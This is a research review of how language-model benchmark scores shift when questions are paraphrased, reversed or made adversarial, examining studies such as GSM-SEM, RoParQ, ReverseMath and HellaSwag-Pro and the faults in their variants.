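| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
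| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B with step-by-step reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

Faghih and colleagues also report a mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differs from the most common verdict over all wordings. It reached 23% for two very small models, Qwen3 0.6B on MATH-500 and Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. On MATH-500, every mismatch was between right and wrong. On TruthfulQA a verdict can also be "not attempted", and the published figures imply that only about 11% of Qwen3 1.7B's questions changed between right and not right. The other mismatches were between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 3% on GSM8K, 5% on MATH-500, 9% on TruthfulQA and 14% on SimpleQA.

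Faghih and colleagues take a right answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not always retrieve it. They argue that lucky guesses are rare when a question has no answer options. This argument is convincing for a single attempt at an obscure name, but less so for nine attempts at a question with few plausible answers. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt would succeed at least once in nine attempts 37% of the time.

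Adding paraphrases to a study can only raise the share of questions a model answers correctly on at least one wording, and can only lower the share it answers correctly on every wording. *The Wording Effect* (2026), which covers eight models and three benchmarks, reports best-case and worst-case scores of this kind. Comparing these scores across studies means little unless the studies use about the same number of wordings.

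### How much of the drop altered questions could explain

Faghih and colleagues had five annotators read about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrased questions and judge whether the two meant exactly the same thing. Their agreement with the automatic pipeline ranged from 92.4% of the pairs for GSM8K to 98.0% for TruthfulQA. If the paraphrase changed the meaning in all the remaining pairs, the largest loss in accuracy they could cause is their share times the accuracy on the original questions, the same formula as for wrong keys. The table compares this limit with the actual loss, averaged over the 13 models.

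| Dataset | Paraphrases not judged equivalent | Average accuracy on the original | Largest loss they could cause | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 87.4% | 6.6 points | 5.2 points |
| MATH-500 | 5.4% | 74.4% | 4.0 points | 2.9 points |
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 7.9% | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 2.0% | 46.8% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

On three of the four datasets, paraphrases that changed the question's meaning could account for the entire drop in the average score. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the model loses a correct answer whenever the meaning changes, and some changes leave the answer the same. The shares of paraphrases that changed the meaning are also estimates. For GSM8K, the estimate is based on 380 checked pairs, and the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%.

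The pattern across models also suggests that faulty paraphrases explain part of the drop. Every model that scored between 93% and 96% on the original GSM8K questions, including Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, lost between 4 and 6.5 points on the paraphrases, and none averaged much above 91%. If wording were the whole problem, the most capable models should have lost clearly less than the others. A shared set of faulty paraphrases would cap all the models' scores at about the same level.

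Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 97.7%. They report that their conclusions did not change. They give numerical mismatch rates for this check but show average accuracy only in a plot.

| Model | Mismatch rate with one judge | Mismatch rate with GPT-5 as a second judge |
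|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

The reply works well for the weaker models, whose answers were as unstable under the stricter check as before. For the three strongest GPT models, the stricter check removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatches. The counts are small (GPT-4.1 went from about 30 mismatches to about 20), but they suggest that altered questions caused a good part of the instability that strong models showed on GSM8K.

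Paraphrases that alter the question distort accuracy on all wordings more than any other measure, because one bad paraphrase is enough to make a model fail. If 7.6% of paraphrases are faulty and the faults are spread at random, about half of the GSM8K questions have at least one faulty paraphrase. With the stricter check, the share is still about 16%. The published GSM8K figures for this measure are also uncertain because the paper gives both 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1.

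On TruthfulQA, by contrast, paraphrases that changed a question's meaning explain little of the instability. Annotators accepted 98% of the pairs, and a single faulty paraphrase rarely causes a mismatch, because a mismatch requires a change in the most common verdict. The mismatch rates of 9% for GPT-4.1 and 15–23% for the small models must therefore come mostly from the tested models or from the models that graded their free answers. Faghih and colleagues limited grading errors by accepting a verdict only if at least three of four graders agreed.

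### Paraphrases that people had checked, and new stories

A better way to tell how much of a score drop comes from the model and how much from the paraphrases is to remove faulty paraphrases before testing. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) started with 500 paraphrases of 100 GSM8K problems and removed 14 that had changed the problem. On the rest, 14 models lost 1.2 points on average, and no model's loss was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 lost 1.0 point on these paraphrases and 4.3 on those by Faghih and colleagues, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.8 and 5.3.

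The two studies used different samples and scoring methods, and a test of only 100 problems could miss a real loss of a point or two. Even so, the comparison supports the suspicion that most of the 5-point drop on GSM8K came from the paraphrases.

Singh and colleagues used paraphrases only as a comparison. They were mainly interested in a larger change, which gives the problem a new story but keeps the calculation and the answer the same. In the example they gave the generators, Susan divides 100 cookies among six nephews after her husband has taken four. In the new version, Mala has baked 100 cupcakes for six cousins and finds that four have spoiled. The answer is 16 in both. Because the answer doesn't change, a developer can generate new variants for every test without working out new answers.

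Five models wrote the variants, either by inventing a question to fit the worked solution they were shown or by changing the facts in the original question but not its numbers. A program then compared the numbers with the original, GPT-4o checked whether the answer key still seemed correct, and another program removed variants that were too similar to the original or to one another. Finally, people reviewed every variant. They judged that 96.1% kept the original numbers and answer and that 99.4% made sense. Only variants that passed went into the final set of 685.

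On this set, the 14 models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, lost 2.3 points on average, and the loss was significant for 11 of them. New stories seem to lower scores slightly more than new wording does, though the two averages differ by only about a point.

Some variants also change more than the story. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun has $1,100, buys four packs of crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left. The answer is 1,088 pretzels. In a version that Singh and colleagues describe as often harder for models, Priya "spent $1100" on fruit and vegetable baskets at the same prices and has 1% of her money left. The percentage adds a step, and the wording is faulty. If she spent $1,100, including $1 on four fruit baskets, she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets, so a model that reads the sentence literally will not give the expected answer.

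### Questions chosen because models disagree on them

*GSM-SEM* reports a headline loss of 4.0 points, rather than 2.3, and another loss of 12.0. The variants behind these two figures come from the same pool, but an additional filter selected them. Three models outside the main test (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) first answered each variant. The strictest setting kept a variant only if at least one of the three succeeded and at least one failed, which left 111 variants. The medium setting also kept some of the others, depending on how similar they were to the original, which left 300.

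| Filter | Variants | Average loss over 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 points |
| Strictest | 111 | 12.0 points |

When the three models disagree on a variant, at least one of them got it wrong, so other models are likely to find it hard too. The filter also favours variants with faults that the reviewers missed. The original problems were not filtered this way. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to them, which would also remove many of the easy ones. The filter makes sense for building a hard test, but the 12-point loss does not measure the effect of a new story.

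*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) kept only questions that one model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered inconsistently across wordings. The questions came from MMLU, ARC and two other multiple-choice tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase per question, and Llama answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. A wording counted as "perfectly correct" if Llama got it right in all eight orders. The benchmark kept the questions for which one or two of the three wordings were perfectly correct, 10,274 out of 31,610.

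The finished benchmark cannot show how common inconsistency is, because it excludes every question on which the judge was consistently right or consistently failed to reach the standard.

The share of questions that passed the selection, about a third, is also not a good estimate of sensitivity to wording. The rule treats eight right answers out of eight as different from seven out of eight, so it also picks up sensitivity to the order of the options. If wording made no difference and the judge had an independent 95% chance of being right in each order, it would answer all eight correctly for a given wording 66% of the time. The rule would still label 67% of questions inconsistent.

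The selection also distorts comparisons between models. Choi measures inconsistency by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over the three wordings, averaged over questions. (The published score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of this average, so higher means more consistent.) On general-knowledge questions, the average was about 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama was the least consistent model, behind even Mistral 7B, which was much less accurate. This is to be expected, because the questions were chosen for Llama's inconsistency.

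After extra training on paraphrases, Llama's figure improved to 16 points, but regression to the mean would have produced some improvement after almost any change to the model. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 4B provide more reliable evidence because they were not used in the selection. The same training made Qwen3 slightly more consistent on both halves of the benchmark. It made Mistral more consistent on general knowledge but less consistent on mathematics.

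In Choi's paper, the scores from before the selection are the most useful for judging the effect of paraphrasing. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.5% on the original wording, 77.0% on Gemini's paraphrases and 79.2% on Claude's. On mathematics it scored 59.7%, 53.8% and 58.2%. The mathematics score fell 5.9 points with Gemini's paraphrases but only 1.5 with Claude's, although the model and the questions were the same. Gemini may have altered more questions or written harder sentences. Either way, the loss measured with a single paraphraser depends partly on which paraphraser was used.

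### How far stronger models still react to wording

Stronger models lose little accuracy on paraphrases. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, had a model write 573 paraphrases of the 100 GSM8K problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used. The paraphrases fall into five levels by how much of the text changed, and the score gives more weight to those that changed more. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the originals and 96.5% on the paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini each lost 2.6 points, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost 3.8.

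Golsefid defined collapse as falling below 80% of original accuracy, and no model did so at any of the five levels. The threshold is lenient, since o4-mini's accuracy could have dropped to 79% without crossing it. Only models checked the paraphrases, so a small share of questions whose meaning had changed could explain all of o4-mini's loss. The results are consistent with those from Singh and colleagues' checked paraphrases, where GPT-5 lost 0.1 points with medium reasoning effort, o3 lost 0.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.8. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

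Individual answers were more stable in larger models and with step-by-step reasoning, but only on some kinds of question. Faghih and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. For the largest, Qwen3 32B, reasoning cut the mismatch rate from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. Reasoning can work out the right calculation from any clear wording, but it cannot supply an obscure fact that the model never learned. Qwen3 32B answered only about 4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and most of its mismatches there were switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

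*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same combination of steady scores and changing answers in four specialised medical models that answer questions about microscope slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. The most stable model, SlideChat, scored about as well when it received the wrong slide or no slide. It was evidently guessing from the text much of the time, and such guesses can easily change with the wording.

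*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to paraphrase questions so that other models would answer them incorrectly. When Qwen2.5 3B was tested on these paraphrases, the ones it got wrong were about as long and grammatically complex as the ones it got right. A developer therefore cannot find the wordings that cause failures just by looking for long or complicated sentences.

### Is it memorisation?

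Many researchers treat a drop in accuracy on paraphrased questions as a sign of contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer may recall it only in the familiar wording. Lunardi and colleagues suggest contamination as an explanation because more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks. The correlation was weak (−0.33) and not significant, and it was based on six benchmarks, all released between 2017 and 2020.

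If recall of the original wording were the main reason answers changed under paraphrasing, far more answers should turn from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On TruthfulQA, the two rates were close. For GPT-4.1, about 4.4% of all questions went from right to not right when the most common verdict replaced the original one, and about 3.2% went the other way. Faghih and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. Their result makes a large overall effect of recall unlikely, though it does not rule out recall on some questions.

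Singh and colleagues also tried new stories on three tests outside mathematics, with two models. Scores fell by about 5 points on a part of BIG-Bench Hard, a popular test from 2022, hardly changed on a test from 2024, and rose by about 3 points on one from late 2025. Memorisation would produce this order, but the variants may not be equally sound. In their example from BIG-Bench Hard, a restaurant has a happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and serves dinner from 5pm to 10pm, and the task is to choose the period that covers both. The answer marked correct is 2pm to 8pm, but the actual correct answer, 2pm to 10pm, is not among the options.

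The clearest case of recall comes from a variant that failed the human review. The original GSM8K problem mixes a grape drink with a peach drink that is four-sixths water, and its answer is 14 litres of water. The variant changed the peach drink to 60% water, which makes the right answer 13.4. Llama 4 Maverick still answered 14. It multiplied the amount of peach drink by two-thirds, which matches the four-sixths in the original problem and appears nowhere in the variant. The usual scoring would have marked this answer correct. Variants that keep the original answer can therefore also reward recall, and a model that has memorised GSM8K may show no drop in score on them.

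## What happens to scores when questions are reversed

A reversed question has a different correct answer from the original and usually needs a different calculation, so a change in score is less surprising than it would be for a paraphrase. Models from 2023 did far worse on reversed problems than on the originals. Later models show smaller and more uneven changes, and some score higher on the reversed version. These results are hard to interpret because reversing a problem can also make it harder, oddly worded or impossible to answer.

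### How to reverse a word problem

Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023), in *Fill in the Blank*, reversed a GSM8K problem about a man who buys 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that price, and the answer is $64. The reversal takes three steps:

1. Mask one number. Here, the 60 becomes a blank.
2. Supply the original answer, $64.
3. Ask for the missing number. The new key is 60.

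This variant has exactly one solution. Eight glasses at full price cost $40, which leaves $24 for the other eight. That is $3 each, or 60% of $5.

Let f(v) be the answer to the original problem when the masked number is v and everything else stays the same. If the original number is v₀ and the original answer is y, then f(v₀) = y. The variant has a unique answer only if no other possible value of v gives y. Many ordinary problems fail this condition, as the table shows. The table's first three examples are invented, and the last is from Deb and colleagues' data.

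| Original problem | Masked number | Supplied answer | Values that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pupils travel in minibuses with 12 seats. How many minibuses do they need? | 50 | 5 | every whole number from 49 to 60 |
| Ann scores 7 points and Ben scores 9. What is the highest score? | 7 | 9 | every whole number from 0 to 9 |
| 3 friends split a $10 bill equally. How much does each pay, to the nearest cent? | 3 | $3.33 | none, if the variant drops the rounding |
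| A bus carries 28 children. 82 get on, some get off, and 30 are then on board. How many more got on than off? | 82 | 2 | many |

In the bus problem, the difference is 2 no matter how many children got on, so a solver cannot recover the masked number. The answer key may also be impossible, because if only the children already on the bus got off, at most 28 did, so at most 30 got on.

Substituting the answer key into the original problem checks that f(v₀) = y. This reveals the error in the $10 bill question, because $10 divided by three is not exactly $3.33. It doesn't reveal that the minibus variant has 12 solutions, because the key of 50 pupils is one of them and does require five minibuses. An exhaustive search finds all 12 by computing f for every possible value and counting the results that equal y. For the glasses question, it finds only one whole percentage that works. If fractions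 are possible, a program can solve the equation instead. Either way, somebody must first translate the question into the right f, which is difficult for everyday scenes such as the backward items in HellaSwag-Pro.

Some newer tests use problems designed to have only one solution. *A2RBench* (2026), a system that generates abstract puzzles, writes each rule as a program f with an inverse g and checks that g(f(x)) = x. If this holds for every possible input, no two inputs can share an output, because g would have to turn that output back into both of them. Checking a single input isn't enough. If 50 and 51 pupils both need five minibuses, a g that always turns five minibuses into 50 pupils passes for 50 and fails for 51. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests models on encoding and decoding with transformations that give every input its own output, so each decoding question has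 exactly one answer.

### From checking answers to testing models

The method started as a way to check answers. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, used masked numbers to choose between a model's candidate answers. Their example question asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The model gave the correct answer, 21, in 16 of 40 attempts and answered 23 in the other 24, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong answer.

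Jiang and colleagues then masked the 69 and asked the model to recover it, supplying each candidate answer in turn. The model recovered 69 in all ten attempts when given 21, but calculated 75 every time when given 23. The method multiplies each candidate's share of the forward votes by its share of the successful backward attempts and takes the square root, which gives 21 clearly the highest score. Self-Verification, an earlier method from 2022, also masked numbers but first had a model rewrite the question and candidate answer as a statement.

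An ambiguous masked question does limited harm when it is used to choose among candidate answers, because it gives little reason to prefer any of them, but as a test item it causes the benchmark to mark right answers wrong.

*MetaMath* (2023) used both methods to turn GSM8K into a test of 1,270 backward questions, on which small mathematical models did poorly. The paper connects these failures to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions about what B is. The comparison is loose because the reversal curse concerns recall of a fact learned in training, while a reversed word problem contains all the facts the model needs.

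### The large drops of 2023

Deb and colleagues reversed 1,272 problems from GSM8K, 1,000 from SVAMP and 600 from MultiArith, another set of school word problems. A program masked the second number in each problem. The models saw eight worked examples before each question.

| Problems | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, forward / backward | 92.8% / 38.6% | 58.4% / 10.8% | 60.5% / 15.2% | 37.0% / 6.8% |
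| SVAMP, forward / backward | 90.5% / 43.9% | 79.1% / 20.4% | 73.7% / 11.2% | 70.3% / 20.3% |
| MultiArith, forward / backward | 97.8% / 54.8% | 97.0% / 14.5% | 95.7% / 6.3% | 89.2% / 11.0% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and even then they partly reflected an awkward format. The models received the problem with a blank in it, still ending in the original question, followed by the original answer. When Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 first rewrite the problem with an x in the blank and an instruction to find x, its backward accuracy rose from 14.5% to 71.7% on MultiArith and from 10.8% to 36.1% on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 did both the rewriting and the solving, so it could solve many of the problems it had seemed unable to solve.

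Faulty variants probably explain little of the drop on GSM8K. Deb and colleagues inspected 50 backward GSM8K problems that their strongest method had failed to solve, and found that the blank could be determined in all of them. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of such problems could still be faulty. They did not report the same check for SVAMP, the source of the bus problem.

In ten of the 50 problems, the missing number could be worked out from the rest of the question, without the supplied answer. In one, a man cuts a board into a certain number of pieces, and the problem then describes "the longer piece" and "the shorter piece", so the missing number is two. Such a problem is valid in that it has one answer, but it does not test backward reasoning.

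### Why masked phrases need marking by hand

Deb and colleagues also masked whole phrases in 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, a football team played 22 games and won 15, and the missing phrase was that it won eight more than it lost. "They lost 7 games" would fit equally well. A program would have to recognise every phrase that leads to the right answer, rather than just compare two numbers, so the researchers put each proposed phrase into the problem, solved it by hand and checked whether the answer matched.

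GPT-3.5 produced an acceptable phrase for 22 of the 100 problems, compared with 80% accuracy on the originals. But in 14 problems its phrase just restated the answer, as in "They won 15 games". Deb and colleagues counted these as correct because they meet the condition. A stricter rule would have to define how much work the phrase must leave for the reader.

### ReverseMath

In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated both the rewriting and the checking. Their program finds the numbers in a problem, including those written as words, and masks one at random. It then states the original answer as a known fact and adds a question about the masked number. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a naturally worded problem.

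Gemini 3 Flash also verifies the rewritten problems. It receives only the rewritten problem and must either solve it or report that it has several answers or reveals the answer. A program accepts the problem if Gemini's answer equals the masked number, and otherwise the system tries again. One rejected problem was about seating "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" at a round table, where masking the 3 doesn't hide it because a reader can count the names.

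Solving the problem is a stricter test than substituting the key. For the minibus variant, a solver might well answer 60, which does not match the key of 50. But the check can still miss a second solution if Gemini overlooks it. If the problem is famous, Gemini could also recall the masked number from training even if the text does not determine it. Zhao and colleagues report no human check of the accepted problems. The verifier also discards valid problems it cannot solve. Few were lost this way, since the system produced an accepted version of at least 93% of the problems in every test.

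Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Nemotron, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered every problem ten times. The table gives averages over the 20 models, calculated from their published scores. AgentCoMa problems require both arithmetic and common sense, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

| Test | Reversed problems | Original | Reversed | Models that scored lower on reversed problems |
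|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96 | 80.0% | 77.0% | 15 of 20 |
| MGSM (11 languages) | 1,100 | 61.9% | 61.1% | 8 of 20 |
| MATH-500 | 100 | 55.7% | 55.9% | 7 of 20 |
| AgentCoMa | 176 | 43.7% | 38.8% | 14 of 20 |
| AIME 2024 | 28 | 20.9% | 18.3% | 12 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 28 | 14.1% | 22.7% | 6 of 20 |

Reversing questions lowered some scores and raised others. On GSM8K, weaker models' scores fell the most. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 57.4% to 42.9%, while Qwen2.5 32B fell from 96.4% to 95.6% and Gemma 3 27B improved slightly. On AIME 2025, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.1% to 23.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gains partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. Another likely reason is that the number masked in the reversed question is often easier to guess than the original answer, which can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

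A limit on answer length may have caused some of the losses. Zhao and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer on AIME and 4,096 on the other tests. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about twice as many tokens on AIME and four times as many on MATH-500. It scored 48.3% on AIME 2024, with answers averaging 11,137 tokens, and 89.6% on MATH-500, with answers averaging 4,500. In the ReverseMath experiment, it scored only 30.0% and 64.7% on the original problems, which suggests that many of its answers were cut off.

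If reversed problems need longer reasoning, the limit would lower scores on them even when the model was reasoning correctly. All nine DeepSeek, Nemotron and Qwen3 models, which can reason at length, lost between 5 and 19 points on AIME 2024, while eight of the other 11 models gained. The nine also started with higher scores, so their scores had more room to fall.

### Greater difficulty or a repeated answer?

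As with paraphrases, results on individual problems can change much more than the average score. On MATH-500, the average barely moved, but models went from mostly right on the original to mostly wrong on the reversed version in 13.5% of cases. Changes in the other direction must have been about as common. Given the models' scores, the right-to-wrong rate would be about 22% if success on the two versions were unrelated, so models are more likely to solve a reversed problem if they can solve the original.

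Zhao and colleagues suggest that these failures may occur because the reversed problem is harder or because the model is biased toward the original answer, which they call answer anchoring. They measure a reversed problem's difficulty as the share of attempts across all models that are wrong. They count anchoring when a model that solved the original problem gives the same answer to the reversed version.

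| Test | Right on original, wrong on reversed | Average difficulty of these reversed problems | Average difficulty of all reversed problems | Share of these failures that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.3% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.8% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.1% |
| MATH-500 | 13.5% | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.5% |
| MGSM, English | 14.1% | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.7% |
| MGSM, Swahili | 11.5% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 3.7% |
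| MGSM, nine other languages | 11.9–15.6% | 0.44–0.59 | 0.35–0.61 | 1.3–2.7% |

The fourth column is derived from the average reversed accuracy that Zhao and colleagues report. For AgentCoMa, they give 0.93 for difficulty and 2.1% for repeated answers. However, the same row lists an original accuracy of 1.6%, which conflicts with the 43.7% average in their main results.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the AIME failures mainly to greater difficulty. The evidence is weak, because almost all reversed AIME problems are hard and the failed ones were not especially hard compared with the rest. It is stronger for MATH-500 and English MGSM, where failures were concentrated on problems that other models also got wrong. Even there, this measure of difficulty cannot show that reversal made a problem harder, because it ignores the original's difficulty and a faulty reversed problem would also look difficult.

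In at least 96% of the MGSM failures in every language, the model gave a wrong answer other than the original one, so repeating the original answer can directly explain only a small part of the losses. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless argue that many of the failures come from attraction to the original answer.

A model can also repeat the original answer without recalling it from memory, because the reversed problem states that answer. The reversed GSM8K problems at first contained both the original question and the new one, and 5.7% of all the models' answers matched the original answer. After Gemini rewrote the problems, 1.4% did, which suggests that many of the repeats came from models answering the original question instead of the new one. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers without reversing the problem, 1.8% of answers matched the original.

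One published example looks more like anchoring. The model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, but its output then stated that a number of feet cannot be negative and used a false calculation to reach the original answer, 20. If the quantity was a length, however, the negative answer key was a fault in the problem, and there was a reason to look for another answer. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive because they had no access to the models' training data.

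### Other backward tests

*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies mathematics problems in nine ways, the last of which is reversal. GPT-4 masked a number in each problem and added the original answer, and a second GPT-4 prompt checked whether the new problem was solvable. In one example, Ali has $21, receives half of Leila's money and ends up with $71, and the task is to find how much Leila had. If GPT-4 could not produce an acceptable variant in ten tries, the researchers left that problem out of the reversal test.

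The instructions for the check show GPT-4 how to substitute the key and confirm that it gives the original answer. This check does not rule out other solutions. Five annotators approved 95.0% of a sample of accepted backward variants, but they worked from the same instructions, so they may also have missed variants with more than one solution.

| Model | GSM8K, forward / backward | MATH, forward / backward |
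|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.4% / 82.8% | 75.8% / 72.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8% / 66.8% | 48.2% / 55.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.2% / 78.6% | 61.5% / 69.6% |

All three models lost 12 to 17 points on GSM8K when the questions were reversed. A 5% rate of faulty variants would explain at most about 5 points of that loss. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-3.5 and Gemini scored higher on the reversed versions than on the originals. Working back from a known answer can evidently be easier than finding it, although omitting some problems may also have helped.

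The backward subsets in *Constructing Reverse Thinking* contain existing problems, not reversed ones. Liu, Li and colleagues picked 171 problems that they judged easier to solve by working backwards, but they do not explain how they judged this. The published percentages fit 79 problems from GSM8K, 80 from MATH-500 and 12 from AIME.

Qwen3 14B, a 2025 model, scored 92.4% on the GSM8K subset and 96.4% on all of GSM8K. On MATH-500, it scored 91.3% on the subset and 93.6% on the full set. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the selected problems may be harder. Liu, Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 write 300 new backward questions, on which Qwen3 14B scored 90.3%. Only a third of these questions swap a known and an unknown quantity. The rest ask for the conditions behind an intermediate result or for the error in a solution, and the published score combines all three types.

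### Does failing backward mean not understanding?

People who understand a problem can still fail its reversed version, though researchers often take this pattern in a model as evidence that it never understood the problem. Children generally find word problems harder when the unknown is the starting amount than when it is the result. Wording also affects performance. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, found that beginning algebra students solved simple story problems more often than equivalent equations. Few teachers would conclude that a student who solved only the story problem did not understand the quantities in it.

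Deb and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can recognise a solution it cannot find. They filled in the blanks in GSM8K problems and had GPT-3.5 check whether each completed problem led to the original answer. GPT-3.5 accepted 76% of the correct numbers and rejected 93% of the wrong ones, although it could correctly fill in only 11% of the blanks itself under the original prompt. The wrong numbers were two to ten times too large, so many were easy to reject. Still, the model could often follow the relation between the numbers when it did not have to work backwards.

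A fair test needs a control problem that is as difficult as the reversed one but can be solved in the order it is told. For the glasses, the control might read: "Kylar has $64. He buys eight glasses at $5 each and spends the rest on eight cheaper glasses. What percentage of $5 does each cheaper glass cost?" The arithmetic and the answer are the same as in the reversed problem. A researcher would also need to match text length and use people, or models outside the study, to confirm that the two versions are about equally difficult once the solver knows the steps.

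Suppose a model scores 95% on the original problems and 83% on the reversed ones. If it also scores 83% on the controls, the whole loss comes from greater difficulty. If it scores 95% on the controls, the 12-point loss comes from having to work backwards. If a model's results on the reversed problem and its control differed for 30% of the pairs, the test would need about 1,300 pairs to estimate the difference between the two scores with a margin of error of 3 points.

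If reversing the questions lowered scores by more than the controls explain, that would show a weakness in working backwards, not a general lack of understanding. To show that the model had memorised the originals, the researcher would need a second set of seed questions written after the model's training, with their own reversed versions and controls. If the model had memorised the old seeds, the gap between original and reversed scores should be larger for them than for the new ones, after subtracting the part that the controls explain.

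## What happens to scores when questions are made adversarial

Adversarial variants, which are meant to be hard for models but not for competent people, lower scores much more than paraphrases do. How much of this drop reflects a weakness in the models depends on the kind of change and, to a surprising degree, on how researchers determine a model's answer.

### What a checker has to prove

Some adversarial changes keep the original question's correct answer, and others change it. Most examples in the table start from a GSM8K problem that several research groups have altered. In the original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day.

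| Change | Example | Key | What a checker must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant statement | Janet's cows also give milk, which she keeps | still $18 | No sensible reading of the statement changes the answer |
| Changed condition | The ducks lay 20 eggs, she eats five and the price is $2.50 | $27.50 | The new key follows from the new text, and the old key no longer does |
| Negation | Three people want to sell shares to the public. Which business structure should they *not* adopt? | a limited liability company | Exactly one option fails to meet their need |
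| Missing information | The problem no longer gives the number of eggs | no answer is possible | At least two ways of filling the gap fit the text and lead to different answers |

A statement meant to be irrelevant fails if it could change the answer under even one sensible reading. Under this demanding standard, GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the statements in the new NoOp-style items. Simple arithmetic can prove that a problem is missing information. Janet earns $18 if the ducks lay 16 eggs and $26 if they lay 20, and the shortened problem is consistent with both.

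Adding "not" to an ordinary four-option multiple-choice question turns its three wrong options into right answers, so the generator has to replace at least two of them. In the business example from *SAGE*, it kept the limited liability company and replaced the other two with structures that can sell shares to the public.

### Seven ways to change a HellaSwag item

For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li and colleagues applied seven kinds of change to 1,600 seed items in English and Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen-Max generated 24,260 candidates from a written rule and a few examples for each type. Human annotators kept 11,200 (46%), one of each type per seed. The rejected candidates included variants that broke the rule for their type, had several right options or made no sense. The share of sound candidates was probably higher than 46%, because the annotators needed only one per type for each seed and may have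 dropped some good ones.

Li and colleagues then checked 100 of the accepted variants against the guidelines and approved 95. The 95% confidence interval for the approval rate across the whole set is about 89% to 98%. A sample of this size would include only about 14 variants of each type, too few to show whether one type is much worse than the others.

The Chinese seeds, written by Qwen-Max, went through their own adversarial step. Models rejected some of the wrong endings too easily, so a model rewrote those endings and kept the versions that fooled other models. Annotators examined 5,209 of the resulting items and kept 2,451, or 47%. They had kept 95% at an earlier stage, before the adversarial step. The two checks used different criteria, but one would expect a large rise in rejections if many of the supposedly wrong endings fooled models because they were correct.

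One published item that passed may have more than one plausible ending. In it, Lili takes a cultural tour of Kyoto and watches a geisha performance. In the keyed answer, she is drawn to the tea ceremony, and in an ending marked wrong, she tastes the local octopus balls and savoury pancakes, but a tourist might well do either. Before the rewriting, the wrong endings were clearly worse. In one, she asks why nobody has heard of her favourite anime character.

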